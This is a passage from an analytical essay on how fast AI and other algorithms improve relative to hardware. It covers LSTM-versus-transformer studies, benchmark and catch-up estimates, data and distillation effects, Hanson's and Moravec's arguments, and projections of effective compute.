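The LSTMs in these experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so comparing them with 2023 models means extending a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude, and a slight error in the exponent changes the result a lot. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure, though the yearly rate changed only from 2.23 to 2.1. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

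The claim that a few inventions matter most is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still produced most of the gain they could account for. In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains largely to many small changes that add up. The ablations are direct evidence against that view for the components they cover, but they don't cover data or anything developed after 2023.

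Scale also can't explain some recent progress. Epoch AI notes in its review that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If most gains came from running existing inventions at larger scale, progress should have slowed when growth in compute slowed. Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless accepts the scale argument in full. It rejects the standard equation, in which capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, and says that research from 2025 proved it wrong "conclusively". For comparison, it considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. This case shows what would follow if treating algorithmic quality as a single multiplier failed completely. The published experiments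 don't show that it fails that badly, since the improvements made to transformers after 2017 behave as a single multiplier should.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

The studies above measure loss or accuracy on one kind of test. More recent estimates use collections of benchmarks, such as exam questions and programming tasks, and are higher. They also distinguish catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability, from frontier progress, the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models.

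Benchmarks wear out quickly, which makes long comparisons difficult. A test that separates the models of one year is too easy for those of the next. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(slope of benchmark × (capability of model − difficulty of benchmark))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. With a capability figure for each model, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from a second equation:

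capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this model, k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. The study estimated k from groups of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, since any differences within a group should come from scale. There was enough data for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

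The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold gain a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Including the statistical error within each group, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. An estimate that depends on the slopes of three lines, each fitted to four points, can't be much more precise. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

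*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and measures only catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that earlier models had already reached. For each of several levels, the author selected every model that had reached it with less training compute than any before it, and estimated the yearly fall from the slope of a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction a year. An average using the author's own weights for the levels gives about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves about every two months.

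The lower figure has more support. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author gives slopes for three capability levels that leave out some of the models readers had questioned. These slopes imply 16- to 26-fold progress a year. The 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights, and the method is fragile when few models reach a level. According to Epoch AI, trend lines of this kind have produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Even the post's author expects a rate nearer 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

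In any case, catching up is plausibly much easier than pushing ahead. A follower knows the target is reachable, can often read how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to produce training material. Followers also care about cost, while the developer of a record-setting model may accept a wasteful method to finish sooner. If so, the first model at each performance level is an inefficient starting point, and the measured fall in training cost overstates the improvement in the best available methods.

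| Study | What it holds fixed | Yearly gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on ordinary text, with the same gain at every scale | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, counting only inventions they could identify, at 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks, for leading models | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Capability levels that some model had already reached | 16–60× |

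These results conflict less than their range suggests, because the studies measure different things, and averaging the figures is therefore a mistake. For example, better training text could halve the compute needed for a given exam score, but this gain would appear in the first two studies' estimates only to the extent that the same text also helped the model predict ordinary prose.

Similar numbers can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of about 8 months, from the fitted curve for loss; about 6 months, from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and about 7½ months, from *The Price of Progress*. *The Price of Progress* measured the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

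Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, but its review gives reasons for caution. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, even though the two networks are recognisably similar. The review also derives a lower rate, 2 to 5 times a year, by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but scores much better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

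### Better data and borrowed knowledge

Similar networks can differ greatly in efficiency partly because developers now train them on different text. Early language models were trained on lightly filtered web pages. Today, developers remove poor pages, choose the mix of subjects and use other models to generate new exercises.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of the measured gains. He compares Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3, whose developers trained it on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. On this view, part of the measured efficiency comes from no longer using computation to learn such things. This is a real saving for anyone who wants a model to write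 code, but not for someone who needs the information left out.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by separating improvements in the model from improvements in the data. For the model, they moved from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's, which includes newer ways of starting, stabilising and adjusting the network. For the data, they moved from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Data contributed most of the gain, but Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models between 2019 and 2024 mattered much less.

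Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. The ablation experiments don't measure this effect, because they use the same data throughout. The fitted curves in *Algorithmic progress in language models* don't isolate it either, because they combine gains from better text with gains from better use of the same text.

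Whether cleaner data counts as a better "algorithm" is partly a matter of definition, and Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress". But the two kinds of improvement differ in cost. A new way of adjusting parameters costs almost nothing to copy once someone has published it, while good data may require paying thousands of experts. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

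Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one called the teacher, makes it even harder to account for training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Efficiency improved more than thirtyfold if only DistilBERT's training counts, but training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. Both calculations are reasonable, because distillation saves training compute only for a developer who already has BERT.

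Distillation mainly affects catch-up progress, because the most capable model has no stronger model to be distilled from. Ho and colleagues got their sixfold rate after excluding models they knew to be distilled, and a fivefold rate when they included those models and a family from the Qwen developers. This suggests that distillation isn't what makes their estimate high. But they note that developers often don't disclose how they made a model, so some distilled models may have remained in the sample.

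### Work done after the main training run

All the early studies cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. This later training can raise benchmark scores considerably, and estimates based on recent benchmarks partly include its effect. They often leave out the computation it takes, because few developers publish that figure. If a developer moves computation from pre-training to a later stage that the estimates leave out, the model will look more efficient than it is.

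Computation at the time of use causes a similar problem. Since late 2024, leading models have produced long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. An estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite puts the benefit at about as much as ten times more pre-training compute, but each answer then costs more. *GATE* describes the exchange with a simple formula:

equivalent training compute = training compute × (increase in computation per answer)^(1/m)

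In the formula, m is between 1 and 2, based on evidence from before these reasoning models appeared. If m is 2, a model that uses 100 times more compute per answer performs as if it had been trained with ten times more compute. A study that measures only training compute would count this as a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Part of that gain comes from a real invention, because earlier models couldn't make good use of the extra compute. The rest comes from shifting computing costs from the developer's training run to the users who pay for answers.

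Some improvements don't show up at all in a count of operations. A program that moves data around a chip more efficiently can finish the same training run sooner and use less energy while performing the same number of operations. Other changes mostly prevent training runs from failing partway through. To a developer paying for chips by the hour, either kind of improvement may be worth as much as a method that needs fewer operations.

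Developers tune models for well-known benchmarks, and some test questions end up in the training text. Both problems have probably grown over time, which would exaggerate progress. In its review, Epoch AI lowers its confidence in fast progress only slightly because models also improve on tasks nobody tuned them for, though it acknowledges that it can't say by how much.

### Neural networks beside the older domains

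The table converts results from neural networks and older fields into the factor by which the same machine appears to become faster each year.

| Problem | Period | Years | Yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated magnets | 1970–1995 | 25 | 1.9× |
| Integer programs (Bertsimas and colleagues) | 1991–2013 | 22 | 1.8× |
| Integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 19 | 1.2× |
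| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 19 | 1.1× |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 8 | 1.5× |
| Discrete logarithms | 2016–2019 | 3.5 | 1.4× |
| Image classifiers, AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 7 | 1.7× |
| Image classifiers, fitted curve | 2012–2022 | 10 | 2.5× |
| Language models, fitted curve | 2012–2023 | 11 | 2.7× |
| Language models, known inventions, 2023 budgets | 2012–2023 | 11 | 2.1× |
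| Language models, known inventions, 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 11 | 1.3× |
| Language models, catching up | 2023–2025 | 2 | 16–60× |

The highest rates of progress come from the shortest records. Integer programming solvers probably improved more slowly after 2001, and no record for neural networks is long enough to reveal a similar slowdown. The comparison also favours neural networks because it leaves out the typical textbook problem, which improved much more slowly, and because researchers study training costs in the tasks where AI has advanced quickly.

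At small scale, algorithmic progress in neural networks looks similar to progress in the older domains. The gain of 1.3 times a year is lower than the recent rate for chess engines and close to the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar. The much higher rates apply to large models, which nobody could have trained at a reasonable price in 2012.

Only occasional experiments cover the decades before 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu describe one by Andrej Karpathy, who added modern training techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Its error rate fell by more than half without extra data or computation. When he replaced the network with a tiny transformer that used the same amount of computation, the transformer performed badly. So some of what researchers learned in the 33 years after 1989 would have helped then, but the architecture behind today's largest models would not have,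 at least on the machines available at the time. The experiment measured errors, not the compute needed to reach a fixed score, so it doesn't give the yearly rate needed for a comparison with hardware since 1973.

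## Why hardware and algorithms seem to have improved at similar rates

In 2013 Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms had improved at such similar rates when people produce them so differently. The growth rates he had seen for algorithms were well within a factor of two of those for hardware. Huge companies make chips, and they coordinate closely, do most of their research internally and depend on economies of scale. Algorithms, as he saw it, come from many small artisans who watch and copy one another and mostly work on their own special problems.

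His evidence was a handful of quotations. It included Grötschel's linear program, passages from a draft of Grace's report, and two examples from scientific computing. One was solving sparse linear systems, in which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. The other was the N-body problem, which is simulating many objects that attract one another.

| Problem | Years | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Software's growth relative to hardware's (logarithmic) |
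|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's linear program | 15 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear systems | 25 | 10,000× | 1 million× | 1.5 |
| N-body problem | 30 | 10 million× | 10 billion× | 1.4 |

All three ratios are below two, as Hanson claimed. But even a difference of less than a factor of two between rates can become very large when they compound over decades. In the N-body example, software contributed a thousand times as much speedup as hardware.

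### Hanson's four explanations

Hanson assumed that the two kinds of progress share a cause and considered four candidates. One was that hardware and algorithms are both digital technologies, so their designers can rely on formal reasoning to an unusual degree. He doubted this because many other digital technologies seemed to improve far more slowly. Another was that chip designers and programmers both benefit from better software tools, but the usual accounts of the two fields give such tools little weight.

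A third possibility was that better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible. Hanson dismissed it because it wasn't the story he had heard. One of his readers had heard otherwise from a former colleague who worked on chip-design software. Chipmakers need good algorithms to lay out circuits too large for people to draw, to correct the patterns they print on silicon, and to find manufacturing defects in enormous images. This doesn't show that algorithms set the pace of hardware progress. Much of the speed gained before 2004 came from the physics of smaller transistors.

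Hanson preferred the remaining explanation, that better hardware leads to better algorithms. On this view, there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on slow machines. As machines improve, researchers explore more ideas, and some beat the best existing method. He chose this explanation because it roughly fitted what he had heard about how people design algorithms, which is thin support. He had rejected the third explanation on the same kind of evidence.

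He also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research, because the algorithms would come anyway, if a little later. He thought self-improving algorithms would be less likely to make huge gains, since those gains would still depend on faster machines.

### Discovering algorithms and adopting them

Hanson soon added a second way that hardware could drive algorithmic progress. Researchers might already know a better algorithm that is useless on small machines, because its overhead outweighs the time it saves until the problem is large. Faster hardware then leads people to adopt the algorithm, whereas in his original account it helps them discover one. A reader made the same point by citing the programmer Rob Pike's rule that fancy algorithms are slow when n is small, and n is usually small.

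Adoption of existing algorithms can make the two rates look alike even if nobody invents new ones. Merge sort needs about 50,000 times fewer comparisons than insertion sort to sort a million items. A machine 1,000 times faster could merge sort about 680 million items in the same time, and for a list that long, merge sort needs about 23 million times fewer comparisons. Hardware speed has doubled about ten times, and merge sort's advantage has doubled almost nine times because the list is longer.

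The near-match here comes from the formulas for sorting. For Poisson's equation on a cube, a machine eight times faster lets multigrid use twice as many cells along each edge, and multigrid's advantage over Gaussian elimination then grows 16-fold. The gain from the algorithm therefore exceeds the gain from hardware by more as grids become finer, and *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) describes grids finer than 64 × 64 × 64 as routine. Growth in an algorithm's advantage with problem size also can't explain Grötschel's result, because he kept the problem the same size throughout.

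### Moravec's argument for raw power

Both mechanisms are much older than Hanson's post. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI research was disappointing because computers were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but impractical on existing machines, which is the adoption mechanism. He also argued that more power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements, which is the discovery mechanism. He compared this to flight, which is very difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings once they have some experience with bad aeroplanes.

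*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply dated two weeks later, is apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials appear in the file name. It calls the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". McCarthy did not think the ideas of the time were guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power, but he accepted that the shortest path there might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

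McCarthy also proposed a test, which relies on a slow computer being able to do whatever a fast one can, given enough time and memory. Moravec estimated that fully processing a million-pixel picture would take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force method for vision existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on one picture.

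This is a good objection to Moravec's claim about known methods, but not to his argument about experiments. A researcher who had to try a thousand variations, at two days each, to find a method that worked would need about five years of uninterrupted computing.

Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain. At Nordhaus's rates, computation per dollar rose only about 15-fold in that time, so the failure of his forecast doesn't show whether enough power would have produced intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he moved the date when cheap machines would have that much power to the 2020s. He also wrote that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware.

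The AI researcher Rich Sutton made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. Sutton explains which methods work best but gives no reason why algorithms should improve at any particular rate. Even if he is right about AI, it doesn't follow that faster machines led to better algorithms for other problems, such as sorting.

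### Barnett's argument and the common-cause explanation

In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used the similar rates as evidence that computing power is the most important factor in AI progress. He listed three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that others can adopt quickly, insights that become useful only on sufficiently powerful hardware, and experiments that themselves take a lot of computation. Barnett argued that the first source alone would not explain why algorithms have kept pace with hardware, but that either of the others would, because algorithmic progress would then depend on hardware progress. He called the conclusion speculative and recommended adopting it only tentatively.

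A critic in the forum discussion pointed out that Barnett had not considered whether a third factor might drive both hardware and algorithmic progress. The critic suggested the time researchers take to communicate, economic growth, and how quickly people learn and adopt new technology. Barnett found this somewhat plausible but asked why other technologies affected by the same factor haven't improved at similar rates. He accepted that common bottlenecks must slow progress in both fields, but did not think they explained the similar rates.

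His reply works against all four of the critic's proposed explanations. The makers of wind turbines and polyester fibre also learn, communicate and sell into a growing economy, but wind turbines improved by 4% a year and polyester fibre by 13%.

The cause could still be specific to computing. For example, growing demand for computation could fund research on both chips and algorithms. Universities train people for both fields. Testing a change to a program or a simulated circuit also costs much less than building a trial chemical plant, so researchers in both fields can make more attempts per year. Hanson's explanation based on digital technology is another of this kind, and his objection to it shows only that being digital is not enough.

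Some of the evidence fits a common cause of this kind, since storage and data transmission have improved about as fast as calculation. But cheaper processors also create demand for disks and networks, and that demand could have driven their improvement without one.

If a common cause drove progress in both hardware and algorithms, the two should have sped up and slowed down together, but discoveries of textbook algorithms peaked in the 1970s while hardware progress didn't. This mismatch also counts against the explanation that better hardware led to better algorithms, though it is less surprising in that case, because a mathematician can find a method with fewer steps on paper.

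Barnett's argument also doesn't explain why the rates are similar. If hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, the two should rise together, but not necessarily at the same rate. One doubling of computing power might lead to a tenth of a doubling from better algorithms, or to three doublings. Hanson doesn't explain why the ratio would be roughly one to one either, and the common-cause explanation has the same gap.

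### Whether there is a coincidence

The rates may look similar mainly because of which problems people cite. Sherry and Thompson's data imply that hardware improves by 32% a year. At that rate, Hanson's range, a factor of two in either direction on a logarithmic scale, covers algorithmic gains of 15% to 74% a year. Sherry and Thompson's median family of algorithms improved by 15% a year on problems with a million items, so about half the families fall below that range. Another 14% lie above it, with gains of over 1,000% a year. So at most about a third of the families match hardware, even by this loose standard.

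Hanson's examples were not a representative sample. They included the science advisers' planning model and physics simulations that Grace described as selected after the fact because they showed software gains. Barnett cited integer programming, logic solvers and chess, three fields where researchers have long recorded performance. A problem on which algorithms never improved probably wouldn't appear on either list.

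Integer programming is one of the closest matches between hardware and algorithmic progress. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a 780,000-fold gain from solvers between 1991 and 2015 and a gain of about 570,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2015. At those rates, solver performance doubled every 15 months and hardware performance every 14 months. This updates a similar comparison that Bertsimas and colleagues made for the period to 2013, so the two close matches should not count as independent confirmations.

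According to MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, hardware improves smoothly, whereas algorithms usually improve in large but infrequent steps. The yearly rate of algorithmic improvement on a single problem therefore depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

Selection leaves much less to explain than Hanson supposed, but it doesn't explain everything. Sustained gains from algorithms are common enough in important fields to need explaining, and even 15% a year is fast compared with most physical technologies. The remaining question is why algorithms in some fields improve rapidly for decades, and only some of the possible answers involve hardware.

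### What happened when serial hardware slowed

Hanson predicted that if hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, serial algorithms should improve more slowly and parallel ones should keep their pace. Progress in serial hardware, which carries out one sequence of instructions, had recently slowed, while progress in parallel hardware had not. He expected parallel algorithms to slow much later, when limits on power force engineers to turn to reversible computing, which saves energy by avoiding the erasure of information.

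Serial hardware progress slowed abruptly enough to provide a useful test. *On the Design and Analysis of Parallel and Distributed Algorithms* (2023) states that waiting about a year for customers to upgrade was a valid way to make a program faster until clock speeds stalled. The table compares doubling times for solvers before and after the slowdown.

| | Earlier doubling time | Doubling time, 2001–2020 | Later rate as a share of the earlier one |
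|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 18 months (Grötschel, 1988–2003) | 4.4 years | 34% |
| Algorithms for linear programs | 12 months (Grötschel, 1988–2003) | 6.0 years | 16% |
| Algorithms for integer programs | 14 months (Bertsimas and colleagues, 1991–2013) | 3.4 years | 34% |

Hanson's prediction, which concerns the pace of algorithmic progress relative to its own earlier pace, seems to hold. Algorithms had improved much faster before, and for integer programs the slowdown is almost exactly in proportion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* instead compares algorithms with hardware over the same years, and so describes the same 2001–2020 study as showing that hardware gains stalled while algorithms continued to advance rapidly.

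The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the studies used different problems over overlapping periods and Grötschel's hardware figure is uncertain. The evidence that progress in integer solvers really slowed is slightly better. Their estimated cumulative gain rose from 580,000-fold in 2013 to 780,000-fold in 2015, or only about 16% a year, if the two figures are comparable.

Even if there was a real slowdown, it may have happened because programmers had used up the easy gains. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reproduces a chart of commercial integer-programming solvers from 1990 to 2019 in which one release brought an almost tenfold speedup. The chart labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog", since the release used cuts that mathematicians had already worked out, including Gomory's. A backlog like that can supply a large gain only once. It isn't clear that slow machines caused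 the long delay before anyone used the cuts well, so the delay may not support the adoption mechanism. Better programs for solving the underlying linear programs may have mattered as much as faster machines.

The prediction also fits only one of Hanson's two mechanisms well. If people adopt known algorithms when their machines become fast enough, serial algorithms should slow along with serial hardware. But if faster hardware helps by allowing more experiments, researchers can still test serial algorithms on cheap parallel machines, running each test on a separate processor. Stockfish, a chess engine, may be an example. Its algorithms kept improving rapidly long after clock speeds stalled, and its developers test changes by playing many separate games.

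Evidence about parallel algorithms does not help much to explain why hardware and algorithms seem to have improved at similar rates. *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) found that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s. That lead began about twenty years before clock speeds stalled, so the stall can't have caused it. Most of these parallel algorithms also don't reduce the total number of steps, so they wouldn't count as algorithmic progress in most of the studies Hanson had in mind.

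### The computation behind discoveries in AI

The clearest evidence that hardware can drive algorithmic gains comes from neural networks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computation, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. In their estimates, a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage is thus roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.35. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the advantage would grow by about 12% a year.

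This is the same adoption mechanism, but it includes the exchange rate that Hanson and Barnett left out. That rate is far from one for one, and most of the growth in training budgets came from higher spending, not better chips, so any match between algorithmic gains and the price-performance of chips would be partly accidental.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the same idea by training a small language model at two sizes. They sorted inventions into those they expected to help at any scale and those they expected to help mainly at large scale. The first group, combined, reduced the computation needed by up to 3.5 times. The second group made the smaller model worse and brought the larger one about level with the baseline. This trend is in the predicted direction, but neither model was large enough for the second group to clearly help.

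Researchers also disagree about which inventions need scale. Sanderson and colleagues include mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and estimate that the gain is about sevenfold in large models. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as twofold at every scale. Both groups agree that the transformer needs scale, which matters more because the transformer accounts for most of the total gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates.

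An invention that helps only at scale may also be hard to recognise as useful without large machines. If it looks mediocre or even harmful in a small test, a researcher with a small budget will probably discard it. A shortage of computation then keeps people from discovering the invention as well as from adopting it.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses the papers behind 36 inventions in two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to estimate how much computation their discovery took. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of the earlier essay.) For each paper, he added up the operations used in the experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Nine of the inventions took a negligible number of operations, though they sometimes needed many chips at once. Most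 of these nine performed the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not need to train a whole model to check the result.

About half of the 36 inventions would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or with hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight graphics processors. These amounts of computation are small only by recent standards. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1973, would have needed about 35,000 years for the transformer experiments, which an H100 could do in about 11 hours at its peak speed. Peter Barnett's results suggest that many discoveries don't need the largest machines of their day, but they don't show whether those discoveries needed the hardware progress of the preceding decades.

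Among inventions that took substantial computation to develop, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. This may be because new discoveries increasingly require large experiments, or because researchers use whatever computers they have. Peter Barnett warns that his figures are not minimum requirements, since people with less computation would design experiments that need less. The figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they could miss much of the computation that discovery takes.

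Economists ask whether research labour can replace computation. If it can, more or better researchers could keep algorithms improving even if their supply of computation stopped growing. If the two are strong complements, adding researchers without adding computers soon stops helping. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Labour and computation are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but almost perfect complements in a version that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The data on wages and research computation are too limited to show which model is right.

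Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental computation as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of its model. Measuring it would require companies' internal records of how many experiments they run, how large they are, and how many lead to a better algorithm.

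## What the historical rates imply for forecasts of AI

Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, which gives about 11-fold growth in effective compute a year. The record for hardware covers about six decades, but most of the projected growth comes from spending and algorithms, for which the record covers roughly one decade.

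### Checking the three rates

Recent estimates put hardware progress at a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 a year. Epoch AI gets 1.49 from the chips people bought between 2023 and 2025. *The Price of Progress* uses a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given level of performance, which is a factor of 1.43. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that operations per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31% for 32-bit numbers, based on chips from the mid-2000s to 2025.

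Part of that growth was a one-off gain from 16-bit arithmetic and matrix circuits, which raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar by 8%, so work that depends on memory gained much less. The choice of rate matters because growth of 1.5-fold a year gives a 58-fold gain over ten years, while 1.31-fold a year gives only 15-fold.

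Estimates of how fast spending grows depend on which companies and costs are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold growth that Genewein and colleagues use. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *Publications*, total spending on computation grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

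Across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, which implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, which would leave room for this.

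Estimates of algorithmic progress in neural networks mostly fall between 2-fold and 10-fold a year, so 3-fold is a fairly cautious choice. As a simple check, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Years to a thousandfold increase

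The time that effective compute takes to grow a thousandfold is:

years = ln 1,000 ÷ ln (yearly growth factor)

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.5×, spending 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 11.25× | 2.9 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms slow to 1.5× (an assumption) | 2.25× | 8.5 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5× | 17 |

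"Spending stops growing" means that developers keep the budget for each new training run constant after inflation. In that case, using the lowest of the hardware rates above, 1.31, lengthens the time from 4.6 to 5 years, so uncertainty about chips matters much less than what happens to spending and algorithms.

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Four more years of such growth would bring it to $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Genewein and colleagues point out that extending recent trends for a decade would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, but that would require spending to grow more than 9,000-fold.

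They also estimate that if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and more efficient ways of running models would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These figures are for repeating what AI can already do. They don't cover training a more capable model, and more advanced models may need much more computation to run.

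The 8.5-year figure illustrates the hardware-led explanation, which implies that algorithmic progress should slow when growth in computation slows. Nobody has shown that algorithmic progress would slow to 1.5-fold a year, and it could slow further. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year and the only source of algorithmic progress were the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate it, algorithms would add 15% a year. A thousandfold increase would then take 12.6 years.

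The GPT-2 record suggests the opposite, because efficiency rose quickly even though the target stayed the same. But the researchers had more computation for experiments each year, so we can't tell how much they would have improved efficiency with a fixed amount.

### Brain-sized computers: Moravec, Bell and Gray

People have forecast AI from hardware trends for decades, and their forecasts of the hardware have generally been more accurate than their forecasts of what it would make possible.

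In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Supercomputers reached that speed sooner than he expected. Blue Gene/L ran 28 times faster in 2006, but human-level AI had not arrived by then.

In 1998 Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the computing speed needed to match the human brain to 100 trillion instructions per second. He reasoned that a computer would need about 1 billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. At the H100's 2023 price, 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second cost about $3,000. He was therefore roughly right that cheap machines would be that fast in the 2020s, if peak speeds are a fair comparison.

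The step from hardware to capability is harder to judge. Moravec's argument concerned researchers' access to fast machines, so the arrival of cheap hardware tests it more fairly than the arrival of one supercomputer. AI did improve greatly once such hardware became cheap. But his estimate covers only the computation a brain uses while it runs, not the enormous amount needed to train today's models.

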